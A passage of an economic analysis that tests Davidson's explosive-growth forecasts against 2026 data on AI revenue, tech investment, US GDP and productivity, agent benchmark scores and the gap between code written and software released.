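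That is only about 0.3% of American GDP. Suppose a sector of that size doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Total growth would be only about 5% after three years, and would reach 30% after about seven, when the sector made up 28% of the economy. If the sector grew by 50% a year instead, reaching 30% would take about sixteen years. So one answer to Davidson's question about warning is that people could see a sector growing explosively for years before GDP growth rose much.

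The calculation assumes that customers keep spending more on AI as it gets cheaper. If the price of AI work fell as fast as its quantity rose, as Benjamin Jones would expect, the sector's share of GDP would stop growing long before it reached 28%.

Investment is larger than revenue. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports the firms' projections as $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so this spending is about 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, though some of it goes abroad or to things other than AI.

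Wachter and Wachter argue that firms spending this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their spending reflects the growth they expect. In their model, it implies a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, with a chance of more booms to follow. According to Windfall Trust, average growth in the model rises from 2% to 7% a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than a quarter of Davidson's threshold. The estimate is also based on investors' hopes, and investors have overbuilt before.

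### Output and productivity in the United States

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1%. One good quarter means little, because growth swung from 0.1% to 4% and back to 0.2% in 2025 alone (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The previous three quarters were all below 3.4%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), so growth over the year to the third quarter can't have been much more than 2.5%.

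AI investment accounts for a good part of the growth there was, but less than the spending suggests, because much of the equipment came from abroad and statisticians subtract imports from GDP. (Chips still count towards world output, in the country that made them.) More importantly, this part of GDP measures the building of data centres, so it would look the same even if the AI inside them turned out to be useless.

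Productivity is a better place to look for signs of AI's work. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output apparently kept growing at a healthy pace.

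The estimate of that output has since fallen. When he wrote, growth for the last quarter of 2025 was on course for 3.7%, and it is now put at 0.2%. The difference lowers 2025 growth by about 0.2 percentage points when comparing the annual averages for 2024 and 2025, and by about 0.9 points when comparing the ends of the two years.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also gives a more ordinary explanation for the rest of the productivity growth: the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had held on to since 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. Firms can do that only once, so productivity growth should then fall back.

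Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), an estimate made before the upward revision to GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the full-year rise at 2.1%, about halfway between the old average of 1.4% and Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7%. Even if he is right, ten years at his rate would leave output per hour only about 14% higher than ten years at the old average.

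### What agents can do and what people finish

Measures of AI's abilities have moved far more. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest model and about 21% for two other leading models.

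OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents finished, unaided, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can do, so the share of all such work that agents could finish is probably lower. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That is more than nearly any professional earns, so this labour isn't yet cheap in the way that Davidson's robots were.

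Finished work has increased much less. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks would easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose coding is 36% of the work of releasing a program. If people code 2.8 times as fast and do everything else at the old speed, the whole job takes 77% as long, and the same team releases 30% more programs. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%.

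One study suggests that the extra code isn't simply bad, though that remains possible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

Scientists report a similar backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their number of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. Jones predicted that ideas would outpace testing, using the example of a physicist waiting for a collider.

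### Against the 2023 simulation

In Davidson's 2023 simulation, the economy is growing at very roughly 20% a year by the time AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks. If a score of 41.3% on freelance projects meant that AI had passed the 20% mark, actual growth would be far too low to match the simulation.

This result probably doesn't mean that AI has reached Davidson's 20% threshold. The threshold is a share of all paid mental work, and freelance projects leave out most work that depends on knowing a company and its staff. It also counts only tasks that firms could profitably hand over within a year. Most firms could not profitably use an agent that fails on more than half of its projects without warning the client which ones.

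The simulation also left out delays in deployment, which Davidson separately put at about ten years. A long lag seems realistic given the early figures on use. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in only 5.7% of American work hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, and only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. If AI had doubled what people got done in the hours when they used it, total output would have risen by less than 6%.

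So ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against Davidson's theory. The lag also makes the theory harder to test, since someone could use it to explain away ten years of ordinary growth. Investment is easier to check, and it has risen sooner than in the simulation, where investors typically start spending heavily on AI around 2034.

Other forecasts are easier to refute. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, found only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for AI able to do everything. Korinek and Suh have GDP tripling in 15 years, an average of about 7.6% a year. In GATE, world output grows tenfold by 2034, or about 29% a year from 2025, and nothing in the 2026 statistics resembles the start of that growth. Cunningham notes that most academic estimates are too low because they assume AI will stop improving. He found no central forecast for several economic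 variables in either of Davidson's reports, which makes them harder to refute but less useful.

### Telling acceleration from bottlenecks

Most of the 2026 evidence fits both theories, because both predict that AI will improve quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind at first.

| Reading in 2026 | If growth is starting to accelerate | If bottlenecks will hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue multiplying from a small base | Expected | Expected, until prices fall faster than use rises |
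| Data-centre spending doubling in a year | Expected | Possible, if investors are too hopeful |
| Agents' success on freelance projects up from 2.5% to 41.3% | Expected | Possible, but leaves fewer tasks to act as bottlenecks |
| Real interest rates somewhat high | Expected | Needs another cause, such as government borrowing |
| GDP and productivity growth near normal | Possible, with a long lag in use | Expected |
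| Coding up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% | Possible, if firms have yet to reorganise | Expected |
| Workers' share of the cost of electronics not falling | Possible only at a very early stage | Expected |

Sceptics of fast growth have the most trouble explaining the rise in agents' abilities, because their argument that some tasks will always be left for people weakens as the list of those tasks shrinks. The strongest evidence on the other side is the gap between code written and software released. Software needs no factories and has few regulators, and AI is better at coding than at most work, so the software industry should be the one most able to turn AI labour into finished products quickly.

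If growth is accelerating, both gaps should change within a few years. Releases and downloads would start to catch up with code as firms reorganised. If AI revenue kept doubling, it would add more than a percentage point a year to American growth by about 2029 and more than two by 2030, which would be hard to mistake for normal fluctuations. The feedback in the 2021 report depends on output buying more labour, so workers' share of each dollar spent on electronics would also have to start falling, though this could happen while GDP still looked ordinary.
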